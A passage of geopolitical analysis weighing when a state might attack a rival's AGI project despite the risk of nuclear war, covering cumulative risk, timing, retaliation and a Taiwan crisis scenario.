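A leader who agrees with Fearon that deterrence will almost certainly survive should hardly ever attack, but one who agrees with Aschenbrenner might accept a risk of nuclear war as high as some people see in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues cite that crisis as a precedent for risking nuclear war to prevent an adverse shift in power. An attack may also only delay the project, so the risk can accumulate over repeated attacks. Five attacks, each with a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war, would carry a total risk of about 14 per cent.

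A state can expect a rival's AGI project to nullify its nuclear deterrent in the future and still rely on that deterrent for protection when it attacks the project now. The attacker can still destroy the rival's cities, which gives the rival a strong reason not to answer the loss of a data centre with nuclear weapons.

An attack on a rival's AI project would offer the most protection early on, when there is least evidence that the project threatens anyone's deterrent. The evidence improves as the project advances, but by then the rival may have copied its models, so an attack on its data centres would achieve less. If the rival has also built the weapons for a disarming strike, attacking it could provoke that strike. The best time to attack would be shortly before the rival finished a decisive system, but an outsider would find that moment the hardest to identify.

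If a disarming strike needs years of building, a frightened government can use that time to hide its missiles better instead of attacking the AI project. An early attack makes much more sense to a leader who expects superintelligence to disarm his country within weeks, perhaps by hacking alone. This version of the threat has the least evidence behind it, but a demonstration of superhuman hacking would make it more believable than it would any other version.

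The attacker also has to judge how much the victim values the project. A victim that sees it as a source of wealth may accept its loss. But if the victim, like the attacker, believes that AGI will decide who dominates the world, and the attacker has its own AGI project, the attack threatens the victim with the same subjugation the attacker was trying to escape. The attacker could lower the risk of retaliation by halting its own project and letting inspectors confirm the halt. A government willing to do that could instead offer, before attacking, to halt its project if its rival does the same.

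One more strike seems least likely to provoke retaliation when a war has already started for another reason. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If the United States and China were already firing missiles at each other's bases, a data centre could seem like a minor extra target. But the country that lost the data centre might see the attack as the first step towards disarming it.
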